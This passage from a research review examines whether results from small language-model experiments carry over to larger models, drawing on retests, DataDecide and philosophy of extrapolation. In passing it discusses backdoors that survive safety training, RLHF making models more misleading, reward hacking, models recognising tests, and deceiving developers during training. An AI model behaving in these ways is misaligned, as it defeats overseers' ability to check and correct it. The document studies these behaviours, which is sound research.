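All six findings changed in some way on retesting, but only some of the reasons cast doubt on the original experiment.

| Finding | What the retest changed | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT beats preference methods at 1.5B, and SimPO does worst | Size (7B), LoRA, better self-written answers | SimPO came first and SFT last; with flexible scoring, DPO came first and SFT stayed last | Strict scoring rewarded answer format; size, LoRA or data may explain the rest |
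| RLHF makes models better at misleading people | Missing story text restored, new model and prompts | Accuracy rose and reward hacking disappeared, but nobody repeated the human study | Most of the story was missing before and after RLHF |
| Backdoors survive safety training, especially in large models and with distilled reasoning | Model family, optimizer, removal data | Most survived safety SFT; the effects of size and reasoning did not reappear | Optimizer, amount of planting, perhaps a confound in the original data |
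| Random rewards improve mathematics | Model family, unseen problems | Large gains in a few models, little or none in most | What the model saw in pretraining, and a poorly suited starting prompt |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs improve behaviour | Larger model, reasoning training, new tests | A small gain on the original questions and little that depended on the documents' content elsewhere | Later training, and tests unlike the documents |
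| Methods that win searches on small models improve alignment | Larger models, and production data in one case | One method failed on Claude Sonnet 4; ten others still helped at up to 14B | Weak leanings in the larger model; lucky scores in the search |

Every retest changed more than one thing, so the last column gives the most plausible explanation, not an established cause. For example, model size differed in most of the retests, but none shows that size alone reversed a finding.

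### Doubts about a result and doubts about its reach

Faulty measurement threatens the original result most directly. In Li's comparison and in the work on random rewards, the counts were correct, but reading them as measures of mathematical ability was a mistake because they also depended on answer format or a poorly suited prompt.

A fault shared by both arms is harder to classify. The missing story text left the experiment by Wen and colleagues internally valid in the narrow sense, but it weakened their claim about standard RLHF. Finding such a fault removes support for a claim without showing that it is false. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partial evidence that repairing the set-up overturns the finding, but they think the bugs are enough to threaten the study's conclusions.

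Selecting lucky results usually exaggerates an effect without creating it, as in the automated searches. The same selection can happen across a field if many teams each run one experiment and only those with striking results publish.

A result that depends on the model or data still holds, but it applies less widely. Random rewards did raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though they failed on Llama models. The same reasoning applies to later training. The documents about well-behaved AIs did change the 6.9B models, and OpenAI's retest cast doubt on whether the effect would last through a full production pipeline.

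Implementation choices can narrow a claim or put the result itself in doubt. When both arms use the same optimizer, the choice of optimizer only narrows the claim, as it may have done for the backdoors. A setting that suits one arm better than the other is a confound, as with Li's value of β, which suited DPO better than SimPO.

If the original teams repeated their experiments exactly, with new seeds and fresh test questions, they would catch results that were due to chance but not mistakes in the design. Strict scoring would still reward the same formatting, and the code would still cut off the stories at the same point.

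The measured differences also held up better than the explanations offered for them, such as that deceptive reasoning made the backdoors last, or that the documents about AI had their effect through imitation of good examples.

### Does sycophancy grow with model size?

An older dispute has the same features. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models agree with a user who has just stated a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Agreement rose with model size, and RLHF barely changed it. Even large models with no RLHF strongly favoured the user's view. This surprised some readers, because a base model only continues text and has no obvious reason to predict that an assistant will flatter the user. One of them tested OpenAI's models on the language-processing questions, first quickly and then more carefully in 2023. The base models agreed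 with the user about half the time, between 48% and 57%, whatever their size, while two fine-tuned models agreed more than 90% of the time. Changing the statistic and the closing words of the prompt made little difference. Another reader asked whether Anthropic's starting model was a true base model or had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant. Perez replied that it had received no such training, which leaves the gap between the two companies' models unexplained.

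*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) studied size and fine-tuning together in relation to factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The researchers tested 56 open models from six families, with between 0.3B and 32B parameters. Each prompt offered a true and a false answer, and they kept only questions that the model got right without pressure. They then added a line endorsing the false answer. When the line cited an expert, models switched to the false answer 55% of the time on average. Control lines that endorsed nothing, such as a mention of the user's profession, switched fewer than 1% of answers, so the endorsement caused the switches rather than the extra text.

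The team measured how strongly a model prefers the truth by a margin,

*S* = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The model switches to the false answer when pressure lowers *S* by more than its starting value. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10%, *S* starts at log 9, or about 2.2. If an expert's endorsement then lowers *S* by 3, it falls to −0.8 and the false answer becomes more likely, at 69%. A model can therefore keep the true answer under pressure either because *S* starts higher or because the pressure lowers it less.

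Instruction tuning (the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant) made models more robust in 17 of 23 pairs matched by family and size. Of the six exceptions, five had 4B parameters or fewer and the other was Qwen3-14B. Tuning added only a modest margin to the smallest models and made them more sensitive, while larger models gained much more margin. When De Marez and colleagues simulated base and tuned models with equal margins and sensitivity, the share of the variation explained by the interaction between size and tuning fell by about 80%.

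Even with sound experiments, a team that studied only models of 4B or less could easily have concluded that instruction tuning doesn't protect against this kind of sycophancy, while a team that studied only models above 7B would have concluded that it does.

The study does not settle the older dispute, because giving up a known fact is different from echoing an opinion. Its base models switched about equally often at every size, which looks more like the OpenAI results than Anthropic's. But that flat rate combined two opposing trends, as larger base models had larger margins but also moved somewhat more under pressure. The study also did not isolate the effect of size, because it compared models that developers had already released, and a developer may post-train its small models differently from its large ones.

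### Fifty findings retested on newer models

These cases can't show how often findings fail, because they drew attention by being disputed. Estimating the failure rate requires a set of findings chosen without regard to how their retests turned out.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, came closer to this by retesting 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each finding's original set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the effect by release date. They then divided the fitted effect for September 2026 by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported and 0 means it has gone. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

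One finding from 2023 was that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. On this measure, the finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. Recent models rarely invent references, though some still do. A finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in individual models.

Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired (44%), 17 had weakened (34%), 8 had persisted (16%) and 3 had become stronger (6%). With only 50 findings, the 95% interval for the expired share runs from about 31% to 58%, and that assumes a random sample, which this was not. Widely cited findings may hold up better than most because more people have checked them, or worse because surprising results attract citations.

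The results also varied by subject. Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger. Whether newer models are more sycophantic therefore depends on whether the test concerns facts or opinions.

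*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives the average life of a finding as about 16 months. That average covers only findings that had already expired, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. About 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication. But the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and the newest had less than a year to expire, so the share that had expired, 44%, will probably rise.

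### New generations and larger models

Queen and Zou's trend follows release date, and their panel includes small and large models, so the 44% doesn't estimate the chance that a result from a small model fails on a large one. A small model released in 2026 counts as newer than a large one from 2024. Newer models also differ from older ones in their pretraining text, their post-training and how much they reason before answering. Once a paper has made a failure well known, developers can train against it, so an effect may disappear because it was published rather than because models got larger.

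The findings also differ from most claims about alignment methods because they describe how finished models behave, which anyone can test by sending prompts. Testing whether a training method still works on a newer model requires training that model twice, which outsiders can't do with closed models. A description can also go out of date without having been wrong. For example, ChatGPT did invent more than half of its references in 2023. But people who claim that a method works because of a particular mechanism usually mean this to hold for later models too.

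A value on Queen and Zou's scale can be low even when the models have not changed. If the original paper overestimated its effect by chance, a perfect repeat on the same model would give a value below 1. Queen and Zou also ran reproduction checks, which can help separate such overestimates from real changes in the models.

### How often a small run picks the better dataset

The best count of how often findings survive a change in model size comes from pretraining. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Several collections were ordinary ablations, such as Dolma without its code or without its Reddit posts. The project used about 820,000 GPU-hours.

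The team tested whether the collection that wins on a small model also wins on a large one. They compared all 300 pairs of the 25 collections. For each pair, they found which collection scored better at 1B parameters, averaged over three seeds, and checked whether it also scored better on the small models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs where it did, and guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80% and took roughly 2% as much compute to train as the 1B models.

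That is good enough to be useful, but it still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Some may be cases in which one collection really overtakes another as models grow. Others may be noise, since scores at 1B varied between seeds by as much as 2 points (one standard deviation) for some collections, and even a three-seed average can put the wrong collection ahead. Magnusson and colleagues say the two are difficult to tell apart. Fitting curves to several small sizes should in principle detect these reversals, but none of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than using a single small size with the same compute.

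Accuracy also depended on the test. Small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the compute, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the 1B models themselves did better than guessing. On two programming tests, the small models' predictions were close to guessing when the team counted correct answers, but about 80% accurate when it measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer. Measuring probability did not help on two mathematics tests, including GSM8K, the test in Li's comparison.

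Much of this depends on how large the differences between candidates are relative to the noise. Suppose two datasets differ by 1 point at every model size, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing one run of each will identify the better dataset about 64% of the time. If they differ by 4 points, this rises to about 92%. The 80% figure is therefore specific to these 25 collections. A team choosing between near-identical versions of one dataset should expect to do worse, although its mistakes would also matter less.

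### Why alignment may be different

DataDecide held constant several of the factors that caused problems in the six cases. All the models came from one code base, used settings chosen by a common rule for each size, and were trained on 100 tokens of text per parameter. Nobody fine-tuned them afterwards. Differences in implementation and later training therefore could not affect the ranking.

DataDecide also trained its models from random weights and studied the pretraining text itself, so that text could not act as a hidden moderator. Alignment experiments usually start from a pretrained model, whose pretraining text can change the effect of later training, as it did with random rewards.

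The increase in scale was also modest, about sevenfold, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and even the larger size is far below that of the models people use. The ten main tests were multiple-choice, and even small models can score better than chance on most of them. A test of whether a model will falsify logs or deceive its user may be so hard for small models that it reveals no difference between methods.

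However, some alignment methods have very large effects on small models, as aligned documents did before post-training. Methods that differ this much are easy to rank correctly unless something reverses the difference.

### Counts for post-training

Li's results allow a rough version of the same count. The five offline methods that Li ran at both 1.5B and 7B make ten pairs. Under strict scoring, the same method won at both sizes in one pair, IPO over KTO. Under flexible scoring, this happened in four pairs. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but the ten pairs are not independent tests because they share methods. SFT's fall from first to last accounts for four of the six failures under flexible scoring. The doubts about LoRA and single runs at 7B apply here too.

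Findings survived much more often in Anthropic's August study of automated searches, where all ten of the selected methods still helped on larger models. That test was easier to pass, because a method only had to beat no training, whereas in Li's comparison and in DataDecide it had to keep its rank against alternatives. A method can help at every model size and still fall behind another, so a small experiment is more reliable for deciding whether to use a method at all than for choosing between two good ones.

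The matched pairs of De Marez and colleagues are an intermediate case. They compared models with and without instruction tuning, and the benefit was reliable only in the larger models, so the answer to even this easier question can depend on model size.

*Mirage or Method?* (2026) re-examined a series of counterintuitive claims about reinforcement learning on different models and tasks. Standard training worked consistently, but many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already well matched to the task, and the techniques behind them produced little learning on harder problems. If this pattern holds more widely, a surprising result from one small model deserves less trust than an ordinary one, even though people are more likely to cite the surprising one.

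## When a result may be carried from a small model to a large one

Survival rates describe groups of findings. A team with one result from an 8B model, and a decision to make about a much larger one, needs a reason to trust that particular result. Its argument usually has this form:

1. The change to the training recipe caused the effect in the small model.
2. The large model is like the small one in every respect that the effect depends on.
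3. Therefore the change will cause the same effect in the large model.

A well-run ablation supports premise 1. Running it with more seeds strengthens that support but provides no evidence for premise 2, because every run still uses the small model. Philosophers of science call the problem of justifying premise 2 "external validity" or "extrapolation", and have mostly studied it in medicine and social policy.

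The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Even an ideal experiment, in which two groups differ only in the treatment, shows just that the treatment caused the outcome in some members of the population studied. The size of the effect carries over to another population if the treatment makes the same difference to everyone in both, which Cartwright expects to be very rare. It also carries over if the same causal laws hold in both populations and the other causes of the outcome are equally common. For the direction of the effect to carry over, it is enough that the same causal laws hold and the treatment never helps some subgroups while harming others.

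### What could support the second premise

The easiest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, points out that the inference becomes easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two systems, because they can name fewer differences. Simple induction can also be dangerous. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, cite the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients.

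Two models from the same family have similar architectures and training text, which may not be enough to justify carrying a result from one to the other. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1995) criticises the same reasoning about animals. Rats and mice are close relatives, but tests for chemically induced cancer in the two species agree for only 70% of substances. Similar function is no better a guide. Pigs and humans both break down phenol, but pigs break down 95% of it through a reaction that accounts for 12% in humans. Related language models can also respond differently to the same training. Random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models.

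To judge how well a small model predicts a large one's results, we need its record of false positives as well as correct positives. In the debate over animal testing, defenders noted that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in one test, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to humans. If those figures are typical, a positive result in rats multiplies the odds that a chemical is dangerous to humans by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a similar weakness as a test of new rewards. It also improved with random and wrong rewards, so a gain on that model was weak evidence that a reward would work on others.

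Their other objection is that past cases may not represent new ones. If most of the 30 chemicals belonged to one family of hydrocarbons, the record would be evidence only about hydrocarbons. Likewise, a team testing a new kind of safety training can't assume that the 80% decision accuracy from DataDecide applies to it.

### The extrapolator's circle

Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. For example, digestion matters to whether a poison in rats is also a poison in humans, and a country's monetary system matters to whether printing money raises prices. Applying this criterion requires finding out which features are responsible and whether the target system has them.

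LaFollette and Shanks argue that an animal is a good test of a hypothesis about humans only if there are no causally relevant differences between the two. Researchers can be confident of that only after testing humans, and they use animals mainly to avoid such tests. By the time they know enough to trust the animal, they probably know most of what they wanted to learn from it. Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle.

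This circularity arises easily with language models. A team could test whether a 70B model responds to some training data as an 8B model does by running the ablation at 70B. That would settle premise 2, but it would also settle the conclusion directly, making the 8B result unnecessary.

LaFollette and Shanks accept using animals to suggest hypotheses, which they distinguish from using animals to test them. For example, the biologist Elie Metchnikoff developed his cellular theory of immunity after watching digestion in the cells of starfish larvae, whose mechanisms are quite unlike those of human immune cells. On this view, a small model is a cheap source of hypotheses that must then be tested on the large model.

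Trott notes that this doesn't help when nobody can test the target. Toxicologists can't run the decisive experiment for ethical reasons. AI developers are usually limited by money instead, so they can screen 50 ideas on small models and test the best two at full size. The circle remains a serious problem for outside researchers, who often can't test even two ideas at full size, and for anyone studying models that don't exist yet.

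### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel's solution is to show that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out the mechanism in the stand-in step by step, then compares the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. If every earlier difference that matters would also show up at some late stage, the researcher only needs to compare the systems at that stage.

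His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers could not feed the poison to people, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Aflatoxin also caused the same DNA mutation in exposed rats as it did in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and the researchers reached this conclusion without tracing the whole process in a living person.

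The researchers could have run a similar check before the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, without training anything. The trial tested EM posterior, a method that uses the untrained student's leanings to correct the teacher's labels. They could have measured those leanings with prompts, then counted how many wrong labels the method overturned in a sample with known answers. If it overturned few, they would have had good reason to expect little improvement.

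Comparing models at the wrong stage can mislead. In the trading-voyage experiment, a few contrary fine-tuning examples changed how often the model followed its fairness charter but not how readily it endorsed the charter. Someone comparing only the model's statements about the charter, with and without those examples, would have found no important difference. Steel recommends comparing bottlenecks, which are stages near the outcome that any influence must pass through. In a language model, a statement of principle is evidently not a bottleneck, and neither is written reasoning, since models in the same study sometimes quoted the charter and then violated it.

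### Objections to process tracing

Howick and colleagues object that people are often wrong about mechanisms. Doctors once gave some patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, reasoning that this would reduce sudden deaths. In a randomised trial of 1,827 patients who had had heart attacks, 4.5% of those on either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful process that nobody suspected, and comparing the known pathway in two groups of patients would not have revealed it. Howick and colleagues still recommend using knowledge of mechanisms where it is good enough, though it seldom was in the six cases.

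Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts the method for cases like aflatoxin but doubts that it helps with new policies. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had already developed cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. A government planning to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them instead wants to predict what will happen. Existing data from the region can't show whether people will hang the nets or fish with them. The government could find out by handing some out, but extrapolation was supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

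Most training decisions are predictive in this way. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking residents how they would use a net. Checking Sonnet 4's leanings would be like testing the mosquitoes. Asking a model how it would behave after training is much less promising, because the retrained charter model seemed to sincerely endorse a rule it no longer followed.

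Even when process tracing succeeds, it supports only a modest conclusion. According to Steel's formal result, as summarised in *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), the cause has a positive effect somewhere in the target population if the stand-in's mechanism contains no pathways that work against each other and is intact in at least some members of that population. That may justify trying a method on a large model, but it doesn't show how much the method will help or whether it will beat an alternative.

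### What the evidence has to be joined with

Cartwright's own account starts from the fact that causes rarely work alone. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, she discusses a Tennessee trial in which smaller classes improved educational outcomes. California then cut class sizes statewide within months and saw little improvement. The state needed 18,400 more teachers and as many classrooms, so schools hired poorly qualified staff and took over rooms that had served other kinds of learning. Good teachers and suitable rooms were what Cartwright calls support factors, conditions without which the policy does not produce its result. She compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, since leaving one out does not just make the pancake smaller.

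A successful experiment therefore supports a prediction only when combined with two other kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the cause can play the same role in the target. In a passage quoted in *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie say that the policy must belong to "a causal principle that holds here". The second is evidence that the support factors will be present once the policy is in place.

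The last condition matters because carrying out a policy at scale can remove the support factors it depends on, as happened in California. The same can happen in training. Li's move to 7B, for example, also meant switching to LoRA, so an algorithm that needed full fine-tuning to work well would have lost it in the larger experiment.

Repeating an ablation on several small models does not show that the result will hold in a large one if the small models all share a support factor that the large model lacks. Similarly, if a dozen other states had also had spare teachers and classrooms, trials there would have succeeded and the policy would still have failed in California. Cartwright argues that California needed a model of its own case that listed what the policy would require there.

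A result can also fail to carry over because researchers describe the cause too narrowly. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, discuss a nutrition programme that succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but disappointed in Bangladesh. Both versions taught mothers about feeding children, but in the Bangladeshi families, mothers-in-law usually controlled the food. The principle "counsel whoever distributes the food" might have carried over where "counsel the mother" did not. Similarly, in OpenAI's retest of alignment midtraining, documents about badly behaved AIs often helped as much as good examples, so "show the model good examples" may be too narrow a description of what worked. The OpenAI team's idea about salience would be a broader one.

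### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They aim to state the assumptions that would let a result carry over and derive what follows from them.

In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there may differ. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the New York effect is the Los Angeles effect at each age, weighted by how common that age is in New York. In general,

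effect in target = Σ [ effect at level *z* in the study × share of the target at level *z* ]

where *z* is a moderator, such as age, and the sum runs over all its levels.

Suppose a training method raises the score by 10 points on questions where the untrained model makes formatting errors, and does nothing on the others. For each model, the population is its set of test questions:

| | Gain (points) | Share, small model | Share, large model |
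|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting error before training | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| No formatting error before training | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Predicted overall gain | | 5 points | 0.5 points |

The small model gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the large model gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A team that tested the method on the large model would probably find no significant gain and might report a failed replication, even though the method worked as before. A share of 50% is realistic for the small model, since Li's 3B model lost about that many questions to formatting alone.

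The calculation needs a randomised or otherwise sound experiment in the small model, and it depends on three further assumptions. First, the effect at each level of the moderator must be the same in both models. Second, the method must not change the moderator, which is why the table sorts questions by the errors made before training. Sorting them by errors after training would make the formula invalid, because the method works by removing those errors. Third, every level found in the large model must also occur in the small one.

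Khosrowi mainly objects to the assumption of equal effects. Reweighting corrects for how common a moderator is, but two populations can also differ in how strongly it acts, or in whether the causal pathway exists. If the method gained only 4 points on the large model's formatting errors, the overall gain would be 0.2 points. The direct way to check is to train the large model, which extrapolating from the small model was meant to avoid.

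### Unmeasured moderators and missing levels

An unmeasured moderator can make the formula's prediction wrong even when the measured shares are exact. Suppose half of the small model's formatting errors are missing required markers, where the method gains 20 points, and half come from running out of space, where it gains nothing. A team that recorded only "formatting error" would see an average gain of 10 points and predict a gain of 0.5 points for the large model. The true gain would be zero if all the large model's formatting errors came from running out of space, and 1 point if they were all missing markers.

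Pearl and Bareinboim describe a related problem with proxies. Suppose the Los Angeles trial had recorded language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a younger age, people with equal skill in the two cities will respond differently, and weighting by skill will give the wrong answer. Parameter count is often such a proxy. It correlates with how much text a model was trained on and how well it can reason, but the correlation varies between model families and generations, so two 8B models may respond quite differently to the same method.

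A result is harder to carry over when some conditions occur only in the large model. Suppose the large model recognises 10% of the test scenarios as tests and the small model never does. The small-model experiment then provides no estimate of the method's effect on recognised tests. If the method gains 5 points on the other 90%, those scenarios contribute 4.5 points to the overall effect. On a score from 0 to 100, the effect on recognised tests could be anything from −100 to +100, which contributes between −10 and +10 points. The overall effect could therefore lie anywhere from −5.5 to +14.5 points. Fitting a trend across several model sizes could narrow this range, but only by assuming that the trend continues beyond what was observed in small models.

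### Behaviour that may appear only in capable models

Some researchers expect missing levels to be common in the behaviours that matter most for safety. To deceive its developers during training, a model has to recognise that it is in training, work out what they want to see, and behave differently later. Researchers can't study a remedy for deception in a model that can't do these things. LaFollette and Shanks describe a similar problem in medicine, where a researcher who wants to study high blood pressure finds that the chosen animal cannot develop it. They add that such failures are seldom published, so the published record makes stand-ins look more reliable than they are.

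The best evidence for this view in the six cases comes from Anthropic's sleeper agents study, where the effect of deceptive reasoning reversed between the smallest models and the largest. Testing only the small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the large ones, although the Llama replication leaves the reversal in doubt.

The opposing view is that abilities grow gradually and only look sudden because of how people measure them. Suppose a deception works only if the model succeeds at all ten of its steps, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the others. The whole deception then succeeds about 0.1% of the time if that chance is 50%, 11% if it is 80%, and 60% if it is 95%. A team running 200 trials on the model with a 50% chance would probably see no successful deceptions and conclude that it lacked the behaviour, although it could already do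 each step half the time. On this view, researchers should measure how often small models succeed at each step, instead of waiting for a model to complete the whole deception.

DataDecide partly supports this view. Using a finer measure than the number of correct answers made small models much more informative about large models' performance on programming, though not on mathematics. Measuring the parts also requires knowing what they are, and a method that weakens one step in a small model may have no effect on a large model that can produce the same result in another way.

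Researchers can also plant a behaviour that a small model would not develop by itself, as they did with the backdoors in the 8B Llama models. This is a reasonable way to test whether a particular treatment can fail. But a behaviour that arose from ordinary training might respond differently, since a planted one may be simpler or more isolated from what else the model has learned.

A behaviour that requires a certain level of ability need not require a certain model size. Before any training with random rewards, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored about 29 points higher on MATH-500 than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. The scores come from different studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that distillation can make some abilities available to small-scale experiments. Distillation also trains the model on the teacher's text, which may pass on the teacher's habits along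 with its abilities. A team that found deception in such a model would have to work out whether it resulted from the model's new ability or was copied from the teacher.

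## Experimental designs that support stronger claims

Most teams can't ablate a training method on a very large model, but they can design their small experiments so that the results are harder to misread. Several designs do this, and the extra computing they need varies enormously, with some, such as a better choice of test, needing almost none.

### Varying several parts together

Factorial designs guard against crediting one part of a recipe with an effect that depends on another part. Khatri and colleagues in effect ran a full 2×2 design when they tested reinforcement learning with and without higher-precision arithmetic, first in their baseline recipe and later in their finished one. The table shows the fitted ceiling on the share of problems that an 8B model solves.

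| | Baseline recipe | Finished recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 0.52 | about 0.61 |
| Higher precision | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Effect of higher precision | +0.09 | about 0 |

The interaction is the effect in one column minus the effect in the other:

(0.61 − 0.61) − (0.61 − 0.52) = −0.09

The interaction is negative because the rest of the finished recipe already provides most of the benefit of the extra precision. The team used three runs of the finished recipe to estimate an error margin of 0.02 on a ceiling. The interaction is larger in size than four such margins combined (0.08), though the baseline runs were shorter and less stable, so their true margin may be wider. The team kept the higher precision anyway, and it improved the finished recipe on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. The interaction therefore seems to depend on the model too.

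This calculation needs all four cells, and both Li's comparison of training algorithms and the repaired reading experiment lacked one.

Detecting an interaction also takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. With *n* runs in each cell and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error is σ/√*n* for the average effect of one part and 2σ/√*n* for the interaction.

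Average effects take comparatively few runs to estimate, because every run counts towards all of them. A 2×2 design with four runs per cell uses 16 runs and compares eight with eight for each part. Two separate experiments of the same precision would take 32. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 participants to test seven components of a treatment for depression. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed about 4,400.

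Results from single ablations can be badly misleading when combined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing various improvements to language models save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted that all the improvements together would cut the computing needed by a factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9.

### Running a fraction of the combinations

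Each added change doubles the number of possible combinations, but a fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a balanced subset of them. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, running the 16 of 32 combinations that include an odd number of changes, with two seeds each. Each change is present in eight of these combinations and absent from the other eight, and within each group of eight, every other change is present in four and absent from four. This balance helps keep the effects of single changes separate from those of pairs.

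The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. A smaller example shows how this happens. A team has three parts and runs only four of the eight combinations. Part A does nothing, while B and C do nothing alone but add eight points together:

| Parts included | Score |
|---|---|
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 50 |
| C only | 50 |
| A, B and C | 58 |

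The two runs with A average 54 and the two without it average 50, but this four-point difference comes entirely from the interaction between B and C. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs (2019)* recommends choosing a fraction that mixes the effects of interest only with interactions among many parts, which researchers often expect to be small. In Sengupta's design, the effect of a single change is mixed only with the interaction among the other four, and the interaction between two changes is mixed only with the interaction among the other three. Running the missing combinations can separate these mixed effects, but running more seeds of the same combinations can't.

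One of the five changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, shows why it matters to test changes in combination. Adding the gate to the unmodified model lowered the prediction error by 0.019, about as much as another change did on average, but the gate's average effect across the 16 combinations was close to zero. A team that tested each change only on the unmodified model would have kept the gate. However, Sengupta did not test the best model, which had all five changes, without the gate, so the average does not show that removing it from that model would help.

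A team that tests only some combinations can run others afterwards. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters (2026)* describes an experiment that ran eight of 16 combinations, then added the missing one that the average effects predicted would do best. That run takes little extra work and helps check whether the effects add up.

### Repeating the training and the test

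Adding a second seed also changed which effects Sengupta could detect. With one run per combination, the design had 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, which left no data for measuring chance variation. A standard workaround put the standard deviation between runs at about 0.020, and only three of the five changes stood out from the noise. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036, and a fourth change and several interactions then stood out too.

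The number of runs a team needs depends on the effect it wants to detect. If δ is the true difference and σ the standard deviation between runs, 80% power takes roughly

16 × (σ/δ)²

runs with the change and as many without. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 2-point effect needs about 16 runs on each side and a 1-point effect about 64. The formula is too optimistic when it gives only a handful of runs, as the power calculation for Li's study of DPO variants illustrates.

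Testing also involves chance, because models usually sample their answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Scores on the 2024 AIME competition, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, varied by up to 15 points.

The team then re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on each small test. Several of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model, a 1.5B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

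| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Three Open-RS models | 28.9 to 31.3 | 21.3 to 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They found that DeepScaleR's gain held up on both exams. They judge that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems, and they suspect overfitting. This is less certain, because the remaining gain in their own results is 4.7 points, more than twice its standard error of about 2.0.

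Reinforcement learning did better when it started from Qwen's base models, consistently raising their scores, but most of the resulting models did no better than Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. SFT on the reasoning of stronger models produced larger gains, which carried over to the 2025 exam.

Hardware and software also affected the scores. One model's AIME score changed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a second. A team that copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper can therefore find a gain that comes entirely from its own hardware or software. Testing the baseline and the new model on the same hardware and software removes this confound.

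Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so their results concern particular released models. A recipe's average effect requires repeated training. If *k* trained models each take the test *m* times, the variance of their average score is

(training variance)/*k* + (testing variance)/(*km*)

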